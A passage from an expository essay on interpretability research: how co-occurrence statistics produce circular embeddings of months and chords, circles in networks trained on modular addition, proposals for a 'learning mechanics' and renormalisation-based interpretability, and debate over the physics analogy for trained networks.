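Suppose that M has entries of 1 for each season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. These invented values depend only on how far apart the seasons are. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the two leading eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1.6. Using these as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle. With 12 months, the same argument gives sine and cosine waves.

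Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics. The circle survived in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons. The vocabulary had 25,000 words, so pairs of months accounted for only 144 of the 625 million entries in M. A general pattern in the text explains the circle better than particular sentences do, since removing the most obvious ones made little difference.

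Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They studied the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. If only the musical relation between two chords affects how often they occur together, 19 numbers can replace the 300 separate entries in the version of M for these chords. These 19 numbers captured 82% of the variation, and the predicted positions of the chords closely matched those in the embeddings. The theory worked less well for stars and other objects in the sky, for which they had only four astronomy books as data.

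These proofs apply to word embeddings. Large language models show similar shapes, but nobody has derived those shapes from the models' training. Language models can also use context, which these embeddings ignore. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from one layer to the next.

Circles can also come from the calculation a network performs. Prieto and colleagues point out that in modular addition each pair of numbers occurs only once, so the inputs have no correlations for the network to copy. The network arranges the numbers in circles because it calculates with their sines and cosines. When the researchers kept only the directions that represent these values, accuracy was still 94%, and when they removed those directions, it fell to 3%.

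The shape of a circle in a network's weights therefore doesn't show whether the circle came from correlations in the training data or from the needs of a calculation. Training statistics can help to settle that, and ablations can establish whether the network uses the circle. The network may use it whatever its origin, since language models appear to use circular representations for calculations such as finding the month five months after November.

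### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to build such results into a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect laws about aggregate quantities, not about every weight, just as physicists often describe large numbers of particles by a few averages.

Their paper reviews existing results and doesn't present a finished theory. The results include exact solutions for linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first. They also include reliable regularities, such as how the loss falls as developers add data, computing power and weights. One line of theory already lets engineers choose a step size on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one.

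Other results concern networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, where researchers can describe the neurons as a population instead of individually. In this limit, what the network learns depends on how the starting weights of the last layer shrink as the number of neurons, n, grows. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the internal features hardly change from their random starting state, whereas a factor of 1/n lets the network learn new features from the data. The scale of the starting weights can thus determine whether the data explain a network's internal features at all.

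Simon and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the theory. Nobody can yet predict from the data and architecture how fast a realistic network's loss will fall as the network grows. The solvable examples with nonlinear steps each cover a different part of learning, and no theory unites them. Many theorists believe that practical networks behave like rough versions of infinite ones, but nobody has stated this idea precisely or proved it.

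The proposed theory would also leave work for interpretability researchers. Simon and colleagues say it will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". For instance, it might show that a network learns its strongest pattern first, but not that this pattern distinguishes animals from plants.

They hope learning mechanics will instead test interpretability researchers' assumptions, for example that features are directions and that circuits occupy a small part of a network. Karkada and colleagues likewise propose two related research programmes, one to predict how structures arise in training and the other to describe how they work together in the finished model.

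### Renormalising a network

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalisation, a technique from physics, to study trained networks at several levels of detail.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the simplification that a network learns from the simplification that researchers impose on it. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove noise from pictures. A little noise hides textures, but it takes much more to hide the overall layout, so the amount of noise acts as a scale. Researchers impose a scale when they choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A small dictionary may have one entry for scientists, while a larger one has separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want the finest level of a tool to match the finest level at which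 the network has learned structure.

They also want to prove limits on how much the discarded details can affect the output. Such limits would have helped Gross and colleagues, who had to assume in their short proofs that many small errors combined in the worst possible way.

So far this is a research agenda, with no new experiments or guarantees. Its main difficulty is choosing what to average over. Physicists can group neighbouring spins in a magnet because the grid determines which spins are neighbours. Neurons in an MLP layer have no such order, and an attention head can connect words that are far apart. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possible scales, including the length of the text, the amount of noise and the strength of patterns in the activations. They don't expect a single correct method.

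They point out that in physics, different methods often lead to the same large-scale theory. Nobody has shown this for networks, and results for sparse autoencoders are discouraging, since most of the features in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries didn't recur with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces are more promising because they are a coarser description that does recur across seeds.

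### Gas atoms and weights

Lillicrap and Kording doubt the physics comparison itself. They argue that a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its atoms are identical, interchangeable and quick to lose any trace of their past. A brain cell may be unique, and its memory may go back to the animal's birth. Their argument is about brains, but it applies to trained networks too. Swapping two weights in GPT-2 could change its answers, unlike swapping two atoms in a gas, which has no measurable effect. The weights also keep traces of examples from throughout training.

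Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. At the start of training, the neurons are also statistically alike because their weights are random draws from the same distribution, and the theory of infinitely wide networks relies on this. But training makes groups of neurons specialise, so a useful description of the population has to include what the groups do, which an average over all the neurons may hide.

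The work on correlations answers part of the objection. Although every word has its own vector, a few numbers describe the statistics of months or chords well enough to predict the geometry of their vectors. These are favourable cases, however, because calendars and musical scales are regular. No similar symmetry would predict Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, so compact explanations may exist for only some of a network's structure.

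### Training as context

Even researchers who accept explanations at several scales could regard training as the context of a network's mechanism rather than part of it. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues lend this view some support in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, which discusses neural networks as models of how the brain processes images. They note that a scientist can claim that the brain transforms images as a network's layers do without claiming that it learned to do so by the same training. They also say that a single model rarely gives a complete explanation, and that scientists can combine models that cover different aspects of a system.

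The embryo suggests that a neighbouring tissue can be treated as context if it only holds an edge still and does not respond to the tissue being studied. Training is similar, because nothing a finished network does when it runs affects its past training.

While a network is learning, it and its training process influence each other, because the network's errors determine its next update. In reinforcement learning, the network also learns from its own answers. The data, objective and optimiser are therefore working parts of the system during training, as they are in a system that learns after release.

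The circle of months illustrates both cases. To explain how a model finds the month five months after November, researchers can describe the circle and how later layers use it, and take the statistics of the training text as given. To explain why the months lie on a circle, they need those statistics, the number of dimensions available, and any penalty on large weights.
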